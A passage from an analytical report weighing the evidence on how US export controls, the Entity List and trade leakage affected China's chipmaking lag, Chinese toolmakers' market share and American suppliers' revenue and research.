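| *Trading Quality for Quantity* | Publicly traded Entity List manufacturers, 2015–2023 | More patents, with lower quality |

The type of control probably explains much of the difference between the 2007 results and Cao and colleagues' results. An importer affected by the 2007 rule lost particular goods, but it could still buy other American equipment and work with American inventors when replacing them. A company on the Entity List could lose many inputs and partners at once. The large drop in patents among firms with American collaborators fits this explanation.

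The United States also imposed tariffs on China from 2018, the year it began adding many more Chinese firms to the Entity List. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Trade War*, found that US tariffs on Chinese exports reduced both research investment and patent filings in China. If sanctioned firms sold more to the United States than their comparison firms did, a study could wrongly attribute some of the tariffs' harm to export controls. Cao and colleagues, like Hayakawa and Yang in their simplest estimates, control for changes common to each industry. This removes the average effect of tariffs on an industry, but not differences in how tariffs affected firms within it.

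Researchers also disagree about which companies count as sanctioned. Hayakawa and Yang included publicly traded companies that belong to a sanctioned group, even though the licence requirement does not automatically extend to legally separate affiliates. *Trading Quality for Quantity* similarly counts 14 publicly traded companies under the aircraft maker AVIC, which was added to the list in 2020. An affiliate that can still buy American goods may lose little. If half of the companies in a sample were unaffected affiliates and the others lost 12% of their assets, the average loss would be 6%.

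Albertson and colleagues found a 36% fall in assets, while Hayakawa and Yang found only about 6%. Differences in method may partly explain the gap: Albertson and colleagues looked for financial records of the sanctioned companies themselves, followed firms for longer and included private companies. Studies of publicly traded companies leave out Huawei, the best-known company on the list, because it is not publicly traded. By Hayakawa and Yang's figures, Huawei raised its research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022. Its spending had already risen by 70% in the three years before it joined the list, so this increase is not strong evidence of substitution.

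State ownership is another possible source of disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' data, private firms drove the increase in innovation. The estimates for state-owned firms were also mostly positive, but there were too few of these firms for a clear result. *Trading Quality for Quantity* found that patent numbers rose by similar amounts in state-owned and private firms, while quality fell mainly in state-owned firms. Quality also fell mainly in fields that Chinese industrial policy does not favour. Since chips are a priority of that policy, the average fall in quality may not apply to chipmakers.

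### Counting patents

Patents are a poor measure of innovation in China because firms have had other reasons to file them. The American think tank ITIF (2021) reported that applications rose from 25,000 in 2000 to 1.4 million in 2018, partly because every level of government subsidised them. If officials gave sanctioned firms more money and expected patents in return, applications could rise even if the firms' technology did not improve.

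The studies also counted different kinds of patent. Liu and colleagues counted applications at the Chinese patent office, including utility models, which usually cover smaller inventions. Cao and colleagues excluded utility models. This difference alone probably does not explain their opposite results, because Liu and colleagues also found an increase in full invention patents that the office later granted.

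Foreign patents face stricter tests in some respects, but few Chinese inventions are patented abroad. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) reports that only 1% of Chinese patents were also filed in the United States. A firm that loses its foreign customers also has less reason to pay for patents abroad, so its foreign applications can fall even if it invents as much as before.

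Citations only partly solve the problem. Cao and colleagues counted citations in the first three years after publication and compared each patent with others of the same age and field. They measured quality only for patents filed at the American and European offices or through the international system, where citation records are more complete. But if foreign inventors pay less attention to a Chinese company after the United States sanctions it, its patents could receive fewer citations even if their technical quality has not changed.

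Findings about the quality of Chinese patents as a whole vary with the measure used. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to estimate the importance of patents from their abstracts, and found that average importance fell between 2000 and 2010 but had risen more recently. In a 2025 article on new research, Boeing and colleagues described Chinese patenting as having become narrower and less innovative over time. Neither result isolates the effect of export controls, but the difference between them is a reason not to treat any one quality measure as settled.

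Lower patent quality could explain some of the disagreement among the Entity List studies. A firm might split its work into more patents, so that the number rises while their total value falls. But this cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Cao and colleagues found that even the number of patents fell. The firms they studied were added to the list earlier, on average, than those in the studies of publicly traded companies, and they used different comparison groups.

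### When the comparison firms respond too

Suppose the controls lead the Chinese government to fund chip research throughout the country, which adds 15 patents at every firm, while being placed on the Entity List reduces a firm's patents by 10. Listed firms then gain 5 patents and the others gain 15, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of −10. This correctly measures the effect of being listed, but it has the wrong sign for the controls as a whole, because every firm files more patents than it would have without them.

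The method cancels out any response that both groups share. Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge that this might explain why they found no effect on research, since the trade conflict could have pushed all the firms in the same direction. The problem is especially serious for chips because China's national chip fund can support unsanctioned firms, and a fab that fears future restrictions may start buying Chinese tools before it is added to the list.

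Unsanctioned firms can also gain from other firms' losses. Suppose China has equal numbers of sanctioned and unsanctioned chip designers, and each sanctioned designer loses ten orders while each unsanctioned one gains six of them. Difference-in-differences estimates an effect of −16 orders per sanctioned firm, but China loses only four orders for each pair of sanctioned and unsanctioned firms. Subsidies cause the same problem if money for sanctioned firms comes out of a fixed budget, because other firms receive less and the country's total research may not rise.

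Sanctions could also hurt unsanctioned firms. Cao and colleagues identified 40 technology fields where sanctioned firms played a large role. Other Chinese firms in those fields filed fewer patents after the sanctions, although the drop was slightly smaller than at the sanctioned firms. A study that uses such firms as its comparison group will underestimate the harm from sanctions.

By contrast, a preliminary paper by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found that Chinese firms that imported the same kinds of goods as sanctioned firms, and Chinese suppliers of sanctioned firms, both increased their research spending and patenting. If that is right, comparisons with unsanctioned firms underestimate how much research the controls stimulated. The bias can therefore run in either direction, depending on how the comparison firms responded.

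Cao and colleagues also used patent citations to trace effects between fields. Chinese firms filed fewer patents in fields that build on the sanctioned fields' inventions, and modestly more in fields that supply ideas to the sanctioned ones. The increase is consistent with sanctioned firms looking for knowledge within China. But a field that supplies ideas does not necessarily supply machines or materials, so this is only indirect evidence about Chinese toolmakers.

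The October 2022 rules restricted equipment for advanced fabs throughout China, including those not on the Entity List. For chipmakers, comparing listed and unlisted fabs in later data would therefore measure only the additional effect of being listed. The EUV block had already affected SMIC before it was listed, so its earlier record doesn't show how it would perform without export controls.

### From firms to the chipmaking lag

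None of these studies estimates how many years the controls added to or removed from China's lag. To convert a change in patenting into years, an analyst would need to know how much faster a chip industry advances when its firms file more patents.

Suppose, purely hypothetically, that an industry's rate of progress changes in proportion to its patents, and that China would otherwise make one year of frontier progress each year. If Cao and colleagues' 9.9% fall applied to the whole chip industry, it would add about 0.4 years to China's lag over four years. Liu and colleagues' 41.3% increase would shorten the lag by about 1.7 years. If progress responded only a third as strongly, the changes would be about 0.1 and 0.6 years. The studies do not show which conversion is right, or whether either estimate applies to chips.

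Patents may not convert into progress in chip technology at a fixed rate. Fabs keep much of what they know about yields and processes secret instead of patenting it. Some patents may also cover replacements for foreign machines that Chinese firms could buy before the controls, and these replacements would not make the country's chips any better.

Few of the firms in these studies make advanced chips. The 2007 rule covered a wide range of machinery and electronics, and Liu and colleagues' sample contains more than 10,000 firms. The Entity List includes aerospace companies, drone makers and builders of supercomputers. Most of these estimates would give SMIC no more weight than a small electronics company, even though SMIC has far more influence on the manufacturing lag. SMIC is not one of the sanctioned firms in Cao and colleagues' main estimate, because it joined the list a year too late.

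Among these studies, Albertson and colleagues come closest to a result for the chip industry. They estimated revenue effects separately for several industries. Because each industry had few sanctioned firms, they repeatedly drew comparison firms at random from the same industry, favouring the most similar ones, and averaged the results. Revenue fell across industries, but it fell sooner at electronics and computer firms. This supports the view that the controls hurt firms that depend on chips, but it does not show whether Chinese chipmakers fell further behind, because these industries include many companies that don't make chips and revenue measures sales rather than manufacturing capability.

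An average across industries can also hide large effects in a few technologies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, divided patents from 2015 to 2020 into about 39,000 technology fields and studied filings between China and other countries. US–China tensions had no significant overall effect on these filings but sharply reduced them in a limited number of fields. Those fields relied more on basic science and had a narrower gap between China and the United States. Similarly, a small average effect on firms' patenting could hide severe losses at the few companies trying to make advanced chips, or unusually strong gains if the state concentrated its support on them.

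## Trade and company data: what was cut off and what suppliers lost

A Chinese company can be on the Entity List and still buy much of what it wants if officials grant licences, as they did for Huawei and SMIC. If a study finds that a listed company hardly suffered, the company may have coped without foreign goods, or it may never have lost them. Trade and sales data help distinguish these cases. They also show what foreign suppliers lost, which matters for the gap because suppliers may do less research if they have less revenue.

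### How leakage shrinks the effect of a rule

Suppose that Chinese fabs would buy 100 machines of a certain type in a year, and that losing all 100 would set China back by two years. The United States then bans the machine. But the fabs have stockpiled 30, they buy 25 close equivalents from other countries, and they get another 15 through gaps in the rule. They lose only 30 machines, so the leakage rate is 70%. If every machine matters equally, then

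effect of the rule = effect of a complete loss × (1 − leakage rate) = 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6 years

The rule set China back 0.6 years, but without leakage it would have set China back two years. An analyst who measures the 0.6-year delay and assumes the ban worked perfectly will wrongly conclude that China hardly needed the machine. The leakage rate can also change quickly. In the second year the fabs have no stockpile left, so they go without 60 new machines instead of 30.

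Suppliers sometimes cut off more than a rule requires. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers were added to the Entity List or two similar US lists. These suppliers then ended 50–75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than comparable exporters did. They also formed 60–68% fewer new relationships in China. The economists suggest that suppliers feared their unlisted customers would resell goods to listed ones or be listed themselves.

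Relaxing a rule does not always restore access, because Beijing may object to the chips, as it did with Nvidia's H200. The American think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule allowing H200 sales could let China buy up to one million AI chips.

### Exports to China after the controls

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, used monthly exports to measure what the controls cut off. The data cover the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia from January 2017 to August 2024, and 32 product categories, including 17 for equipment and 13 for chips and related parts. The paper studied four rounds of US rules, from June 2020 to November 2023, that applied to all buyers in China, and left out the Entity List. Only the last two rounds, starting in October 2022, covered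 equipment.

Their method, triple differences, adds another comparison to difference-in-differences. Suppose a country's exports of a controlled machine grow by 50% to China and by 20% to everywhere else. Exports to China have grown by 25% relative to other destinations (1.5 ÷ 1.2). But China may be buying more of everything from that country. If exports of uncontrolled products to China also grew by 10% relative to other destinations, the estimated effect on the controlled machine is about 14% (1.25 ÷ 1.1).

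The table gives the main results. To convert a coefficient into a percentage change, use

percentage change = 100 × (e^coefficient − 1)

| Exports to China | Coefficient | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −0.243 | −21.6% |
| Equipment from the United States | 0.174 | not significant |
| Chips from the other six exporters | 0.002 | not significant |
| Equipment from the other six exporters | 0.508 | +66.2% |
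| Equipment from the EU | 0.872 | +139% |
| Equipment from Singapore | 0.662 | +94% |
| Equipment from Japan | 0.501 | +65% |
| Equipment from Taiwan | −0.474 | −37.7% |

The extra equipment from the other six exporters was worth about $11.45 billion a year. The estimated rise in their equipment exports is only 22.7% under an alternative method that gives small trade flows as much weight as large ones, which suggests that the largest flows grew the most. Under the same method, the estimated fall in US chip exports is 36.1%. That estimate is more precise than the 21.6% in the table, which is only marginally significant.

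The controls may not explain all of the fall in US chip exports to China. The fall began in the second half of 2021, a year before the broad rules, although US chip exports to the rest of the world held steady.

Growing Chinese demand could explain part of the rise in equipment exports, because China was building many new fabs in these years. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for monthly changes in each country's demand for broader groups of products, the coefficient fell to 0.313, which means exports rose by about 37%. But this adjustment could also remove some of the controls' effect, since China may have built some of the new fabs in response to the controls.

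The timing suggests that stockpiling also played a part. Equipment exports from the other six exporters rose by 28% after the October 2022 rules and by 74.2% after those of November 2023, and most of the increase came at least eight months after a rule took effect. Bonnet and colleagues think this could be a lasting change of suppliers. However, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls during 2023, so Chinese fabs had good reason to order early. If they did, their purchases should have dropped later, but the data stop in August 2024, too early to show a drop.

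### What trade values leave out

The study is good evidence that the controls did not cut China off from foreign chipmaking equipment in general, but it cannot show whether they cut off the machines that matter most for advanced chips. A single customs category covers most chipmaking machines, from basic tools to the most advanced scanners, so a fab could double its spending in that category and still lack a machine it needs for a 5nm process.

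The average for chips also understates the effect on the restricted products. Under a standard assumption about how buyers respond to prices, Bonnet and colleagues calculate that a 4.3% export tax would have caused the same 21.6% fall in US chip exports. But Nvidia can't sell some processors to Chinese AI companies at all, which is a much tighter restriction than a 4.3% tax that those companies would gladly pay. The average is low because the categories include many ordinary chips that the rules didn't restrict.

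Customs data also classify goods by where they come from, not by the seller's nationality. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so a ban on selling them to China can reduce Taiwan's exports instead of America's. This may partly explain why Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by 25.8%. American toolmakers have factories in Singapore, so they may have sold some of the extra equipment that came from there.

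### How much equipment got through

The five largest foreign toolmakers legally sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to a US House of Representatives committee investigation reported by Taipei Times (2025). The five are ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Caixin Global's *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025) adds that companies under US restrictions accounted for 45% of the toolmakers' revenue from China between 2022 and 2024.

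According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, US officials kept licensing sales of chipmaking equipment to SMIC after adding the company to the Entity List. ASML sold most of its immersion DUV machines to China in 2024.

Only part of the $38 billion was leakage, because the rules deliberately left China free to buy tools for older chips. The committee, which wants tighter controls, nevertheless treats most of these sales as a failure. The leakage is the tools that fabs bought before a deadline, under licence or through an unrestricted company and then used for advanced chips. Sales figures do not show which tools these were, because many machines can make both older and newer chips.

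Leakage also varied by type of machine. It was close to zero for EUV machines, which ASML has never delivered to China, but Chinese fabs bought many immersion machines. A study that averages over all equipment would combine an almost complete loss of access with almost none. Stockpiled machines last longer than stockpiled chips, since a fab can run them for many years if it can get them serviced.

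### How many chips got through

Estimates of smuggled AI chips are more uncertain because nobody records the sales. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counts the chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would provide the same computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusted this figure for false allegations and undetected cases and combined it with a separate estimate based on sellers in China. Its central estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

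Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, with a range from about a fifth to more than half. The range is wide mainly because Epoch AI does not know whether investigators detect 10% or 80% of smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000, but the similarity is weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

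Trade data provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling, but part of it could have a legitimate explanation, because two countries often record different origins for the same goods.

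Even with the smuggled chips, China had a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The 660,000 smuggled chips would add about three percentage points.

Smuggled processors help Chinese AI companies but do not improve SMIC's manufacturing. Like legal imports, they may slow SMIC's progress by taking sales away from Huawei. In 2024 China legally received about one million Nvidia chips, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B AI processors, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

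Even that figure for Huawei can mislead, because Huawei reportedly obtained some of the dies for its AI processors from TSMC through a shell company. An analyst who credits all of Huawei's output to SMIC would therefore overestimate Chinese manufacturing and underestimate the lag.

### What American suppliers lost

The controls could also change the gap by slowing American progress. Crosignani and colleagues measured what American suppliers lost when their Chinese customers were added to one of the three US lists. They studied 250 additions between 2010 and 2022, comparing each supplier's share price with the price predicted from movements in the wider market. The 156 suppliers in the study lost an average of 2.5% of their market value within 20 days, or $857 million each and about $130 billion in total.

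The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, relative to similar companies that exported to China. Their capital spending did not change significantly. In the three years after a listing, they did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace those they had lost.

CSIS's *Collateral Damage* attributes the 2.5% fall to the October 2022 rules alone, but the figure is an average over all 250 events and includes suppliers outside the chip industry. CSIS also notes that the revenue of Micron, an American memory maker, fell by 49% in its 2023 financial year, and suggests that a Chinese ban on some of its products probably contributed. If China imposed the ban in retaliation for the controls, the revenue lost to the ban counts as an effect of the controls. But the ban can explain only a small part of the fall, because China announced it in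 May 2023 and Micron's financial year ended that August.

*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, the preliminary study by Liu and colleagues, found that American suppliers' shares fell by 2.93% around a customer's listing, while Chinese suppliers' shares rose by 3.48%. The American result does not independently confirm the New York Fed's, because both studies identified suppliers from the same database and probably include many of the same companies. The Chinese result shows that investors expected domestic suppliers to win orders, but not that Chinese products were as good as American ones.

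The study also found that American suppliers' patents became less valuable and received fewer citations. It measures a patent's value by how much the owner's share price rises when the patent is granted. If a supplier can no longer sell a product in China, its patent on that product loses value even if the technology is just as good. The fall in citations is therefore better evidence of weaker research. Cao and colleagues found that American firms with Chinese collaborators also produced fewer patents in the fields that sanctions affected, so losing research partners may have hurt American companies as well as Chinese ones.

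### Did the leader's research suffer?

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* models a much larger loss than any supplier has faced so far. In its most extreme scenario, American chip companies lose all their sales to China, about $77 billion in the first year. ITIF assumes that they keep spending 17.7% of their revenue on research, so

lost research spending = 0.177 × $76.7 billion ≈ $13.6 billion

That is about 24% of the $56.2 billion that the companies spent on research in 2024. ITIF also models a milder case, based on the Entity List, in which they lose 10% of their Chinese sales. This would reduce their research spending by about 2.4%. Purely as an illustration, if technical progress slowed in the same proportion, four years of the milder case would set the leader back about 0.1 frontier-years, and four years without any Chinese sales would set it back about one frontier-year.

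Companies' actual research spending shows no such decline. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* studied 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. It identified the companies affected by the controls from their statements to investors, then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. After Huawei's listing in 2019, spending rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies. After the October 2022 controls, it rose by 68% at affected companies and 27% at the others. CSIS found no substantial evidence that the controls harmed these companies' innovation.

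The CSIS findings do not contradict ITIF's model. ITIF removes the whole Chinese market and holds everything else constant, so its result follows from its assumptions about how companies respond and would be a poor estimate of what the existing controls have done. CSIS recorded what companies did under much narrower controls, while many other things were also changing their revenue. Its findings would therefore be a poor forecast of what a complete ban would do.

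The AI boom was probably the most important of those other changes. The October 2022 rules targeted advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, so the companies they affected were also those that gained most from the boom. If, for example, these companies would have increased research spending by 80% without the controls, then the controls reduced the increase by 12 percentage points, even though the actual rise of 68% was far above the 27% at other companies. CSIS gives the boom as a possible explanation. Its sample also favours successful companies, because it consists of the members of a stock index in September 2024, and companies that had shrunk badly might have dropped out by then.

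The 2019 comparison is less affected by the AI boom and also shows no loss. But Huawei's suppliers could still get many licences, so it is weak evidence about the effect of stricter controls.

A boom can also reduce the loss itself. When Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand, it can sell other customers the chips that China cannot buy. It then loses only the difference in price, if there is any.

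The toolmakers kept their Chinese customers, who provided between 36% and 44% of each company's revenue in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals US and Allied Companies Boosted CCP's Semiconductor*. These sales weakened the controls, but they also helped pay for the toolmakers' research. Stricter rules such as the MATCH Act would probably increase losses for both China and the toolmakers. If Chinese fabs were stockpiling, the toolmakers' sales could fall even without new rules.

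A contributor to CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* argues that lost profits matter less than companies' relative position, and that the greater danger is foreign rivals supplying China with what American companies cannot. This is a fair criticism of judging the controls by suppliers' losses, because the gap depends on how fast both sides advance. If the leader slowed by 5% and China slowed by 20%, the gap would still be wider.

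Most of these studies measure losses at American companies, but TSMC leads in chip manufacturing. Those losses would slow TSMC only if toolmakers developed new machines more slowly or chip designers ordered fewer chips made with its newest processes. Toolmakers had record sales to China in 2024, and AI companies' demand for advanced chips exceeded what TSMC could make. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the controls barely changed how fast TSMC advanced up to 2024.

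## Chinese toolmakers' gains and whether the controls caused them

Foreign toolmakers sold China far more equipment in 2024 than in 2022, yet Chinese toolmakers appear to have grown even faster. Chinese companies supplied 10–15% of the country's chipmaking equipment before the controls and about 35% in 2025, according to Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell of CSIS. This is the best evidence that the controls sped up part of China's chip industry. It is weaker evidence about the lag, because a fab can replace a foreign machine with a Chinese one without making better chips.

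### How much the Chinese share grew

Gregory Allen calculates in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that in 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China, by value, and 3.2% of the equipment bought worldwide. He also cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate of 15% for their share in China.

| Year | Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment bought in China | Source of the estimate |
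|---|---|---|
| Up to 2021 | 10–15% | Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell |
| 2023 | 9.6% | Allen |
| About 2023 | 15% | Bernstein |
| 2024 | 25% | Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell |
| 2025 | 35% | Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell |

These figures do not form a single series. Allen's 9.6% covers every customer operating in China, including foreign-owned fabs. If foreign-owned fabs made a fifth of the purchases and bought no Chinese tools, the share among Chinese-owned fabs would be 12%. Shares of spending also depend on prices. If Chinese machines cost 30% less than foreign ones, Chinese toolmakers with 35% of spending would supply about 43% of the machines.

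The jump in Chinese toolmakers' share between 2023 and 2024 looks too large to be entirely real. The five largest foreign toolmakers' sales to China rose by 66% between 2022 and 2024. If other foreign suppliers grew at the same rate and the Chinese share was 15% in 2022, Chinese toolmakers' sales would have had to more than triple in two years, or grow 77% a year, for their share to reach 25%. But Allen found that their revenue growth slowed somewhat after the 2022 rules. Part of the jump therefore probably comes from differences in what each source counts.

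The rise from 25% to 35% comes from a single report, so it has less of this problem. But Chinese toolmakers' share also depends on how much fabs buy from abroad. If the five foreign companies' $38 billion of sales made up the other 75% of the market in 2024, Chinese toolmakers sold about $12.7 billion. If foreign sales had then fallen to their 2022 level of about $23 billion, Chinese toolmakers' share would have reached 36% without an increase in their sales.

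Foreign sales probably did not fall that far. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell quote a 2025 CSIS study that found that many American toolmakers' sales to China were still rising. But some decline was likely. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese fabs would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to absorb the equipment they had already bought.

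A ban can also raise Chinese toolmakers' share of purchases without raising their sales. Suppose fabs buy 80 foreign machines and 20 Chinese ones, and a new rule then blocks 30 of the foreign purchases. If the fabs find no replacements, the Chinese share rises from 20% to 29%.

### Did growth speed up after the controls?

Allen looked for a break in the trend of research spending by the eight largest publicly traded Chinese equipment companies. Their spending was low in 2015 and then grew very quickly, both before and after the controls began, though growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. Growth did not speed up in 2022, and Allen concludes that the data do not fit a simple story in which the controls caused a boom.

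Allen suggests two explanations for the slowdown. The first is that the controls of 2018–2020 made Chinese customers and officials more eager for domestic tools while still letting Chinese toolmakers buy American parts and advice. By 2022 that eagerness was close to its limit, so the later rules increased it little but cut off much of the foreign help. The second is that fabs rushed to stockpile foreign machines, which temporarily left them less money for Chinese ones. Allen considers both plausible and says the data are not enough to settle the matter.

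The slowdown doesn't rule out a positive effect, because a company's growth rate usually falls as it gets bigger. Suppose a toolmaker has been growing by 50% a year, and its growth would slow to 30% without the controls but only to 40% with them. After three years at those rates, its sales would be 25% higher with the controls than without them, even though its growth had slowed.

The sample also leaves out companies that may have responded most strongly. Huawei's recently created equipment subsidiaries and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which makes lithography machines, do not publish their research spending. If much of the extra research after 2019 took place at Huawei, Allen's data would miss it. The data also include some work unrelated to chips. Industry sources told Allen that Naura, one of China's leading toolmakers, gets about 18% of its revenue from its battery and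 solar businesses.

Unlike research spending, Chinese toolmakers' market shares changed little up to 2021 and rose sharply after 2023, with no obvious break in 2019, 2020 or 2022. This pattern could be a delayed response to the controls, since a fab has to test a tool before ordering it for a new production line. It could also reflect the eventual success of state funding that began in 2014. The timing alone therefore doesn't establish that the controls had an effect.

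### Why fabs began to try Chinese tools

The evidence on how fabs behaved is stronger. Chinese toolmakers need fabs to try their machines in production, and a trial makes commercial sense for the fab if

savings from a cheaper tool + (chance of losing the foreign tool × loss avoided by having a tested replacement) > cost of the trial

For example, suppose a trial of a Chinese tool would cost a fab $10 million in ruined wafers and lost time, and the tool would save it $4 million. A fab that is certain of its foreign supply will refuse. But if losing that supply without a tested replacement would cost $100 million, the trial becomes worthwhile once the fab puts the chance of a cut-off above 6%, even though the tool has not improved and no export control yet applies to the fab.

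Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), one of China's most advanced chipmakers, behaved much as this calculation predicts. In 2019 it started a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. Allen cites a Nikkei Asia report that the campaign occupied more than 800 people full-time at YMTC and its suppliers and led to several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant American export controls applied to YMTC at the time, so a comparison of restricted and unrestricted fabs would miss this response.

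YMTC had seen the United States stop sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in April 2018. Chinese leaders began to cite the case as a reason for technological self-reliance, and Beijing later told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* concludes that the controls helped align Chinese companies and research organisations that had been less committed to replacing American technology.

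State orders complicate this account. The Chinese government has reportedly told companies to buy domestic chips and chipmaking tools even where foreign ones are more advanced, according to Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly ordered telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. When a fab buys a worse machine because officials insist on it, Chinese toolmakers gain market share, but the fab's yield may fall.

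Chinese officials had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, with disappointing results. The pressure worked better after 2018, most likely because companies feared being cut off from foreign supplies. Some of the orders may themselves have been a response to the controls.

The controls also hindered the toolmakers. Until October 2022, foreign companies could generally sell them critical components and expert advice. Losing that help is a denial effect within the toolmaking industry, and it offsets some of what toolmakers gained as customers became more willing to buy from them.

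### The targets in Made in China 2025

Allen's main reply to those who blame the controls for China's drive for self-sufficiency is that Beijing had already started it. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. In September 2015 the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for upgrading its manufacturing, set numerical targets for chipmaking equipment:

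- Before 2020, Chinese companies were to supply 50% of the process equipment for nodes between 90nm and 32nm, and 50% of 90nm lithography machines.
- Before 2025, they were to supply 30% of the process equipment for nodes between 20nm and 14nm, and to produce immersion DUV machines.
- Before 2030, they were to produce EUV machines.

State money also came before the controls. The national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, invested in AMEC, another leading toolmaker, in 2015. Allen adds that Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's rules. That is weaker evidence, because some of the money could have been a response to the ZTE ban, the Entity Listings of Huawei and SMIC, and the loss of SMIC's EUV machine, all of which came before 2021.

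Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell cite an estimate that China has put $150 billion of public funding into its chip industry since 2014. That total doesn't separate money the controls prompted from money China would have spent anyway. The third phase of China's state chip fund came after the October 2022 rules, but China had already paid for two phases and might well have paid for a third without the rules.

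Beijing's targets don't show what its policy would have achieved without the controls. In 2021, six years into the roadmap, Chinese toolmakers still supplied only 10–15% of the market. In September 2024, Bernstein expected China to beat its 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials.

The Made in China 2025 roadmap's 30% target applied only to equipment for nodes between 20nm and 14nm. Shivakumar and colleagues write that the 35% share in 2025 exceeded this target, but that share covers all equipment, and they say the recent gains probably came from equipment for mature nodes. The share at 14nm could therefore be much smaller.

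### Solar cells and electric cars

China came to lead some industries without being spurred by American export controls. The United States did not restrict equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Allen notes that solar equipment resembles some chipmaking equipment, though it is less sophisticated, and that Naura is a leading Chinese producer of both. He attributes the difference in results mainly to chipmaking tools being much harder to build.

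The American carmaker Tesla actively helped China's electric car industry. It made a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers such as the battery maker CATL. Chinese state media reported in November 2024 that more than 95% of the parts used at Tesla's Shanghai factory were made locally. The same supply chain now serves Tesla's Chinese competitors, and many of Tesla's early Chinese employees have moved to those companies.

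These cases show that Chinese companies can replace imports without export controls, but they don't show what would have happened in chipmaking equipment without the controls. That industry also had state funding and national targets, and it was largely free to learn from foreign companies until the controls began, yet its share of the home market was still small in 2021. Perhaps it only needed more time because its products are harder to make, or perhaps it needed customers willing to take a risk, who were less scarce in the solar industry. Allen himself warns against using anecdotes like these to infer what would have happened otherwise.

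The Tesla case may be more relevant to what China lost. Foreign toolmakers used to train Chinese fabs and help them plan, install and troubleshoot advanced production lines. Industry sources told Allen that this help sometimes included contract research on advanced processes. If that cooperation had continued, Chinese engineers might have learned from Applied Materials and ASML much as Chinese car suppliers learned from Tesla. The baseline rate of progress for fabs, and perhaps for toolmakers, would then be faster than their record before 2018 suggests.

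Another weakness of comparing segments of the chip industry is that American officials chose which ones to control partly because China would struggle to replace the products. McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress that chipmaking equipment gives the United States its most decisive leverage because it is uniquely hard for China to make. That choice complicates Allen's argument that China made its greatest progress where the United States applied no controls, and that the difficulty of each segment predicts China's progress there better than the controls do.

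Suppose the Chinese share of an easy, uncontrolled segment rises from 30% to 50%, while the Chinese share of a difficult, controlled segment rises from 5% to 10%. If the share in the controlled segment would have reached only 7% without the controls, then the controls sped up substitution there, even though the uncontrolled segment gained far more.

### A state aim and a commercial need

Several analysts accept that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2018 but argue that the controls gave companies their own reasons to pursue it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich say that broad American controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American tools, because customers no longer trusted American suppliers. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two toolmakers that could gain from looser controls, funded the study.

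American toolmakers have an interest in this debate, but they also know which orders they have lost. They told CSIS that their sales in China would have been growing significantly faster if Chinese fabs had not been designing out American equipment, according to the 2025 study that Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell quote. However, some of those orders went to suppliers in third countries, such as Japan, rather than to Chinese toolmakers.

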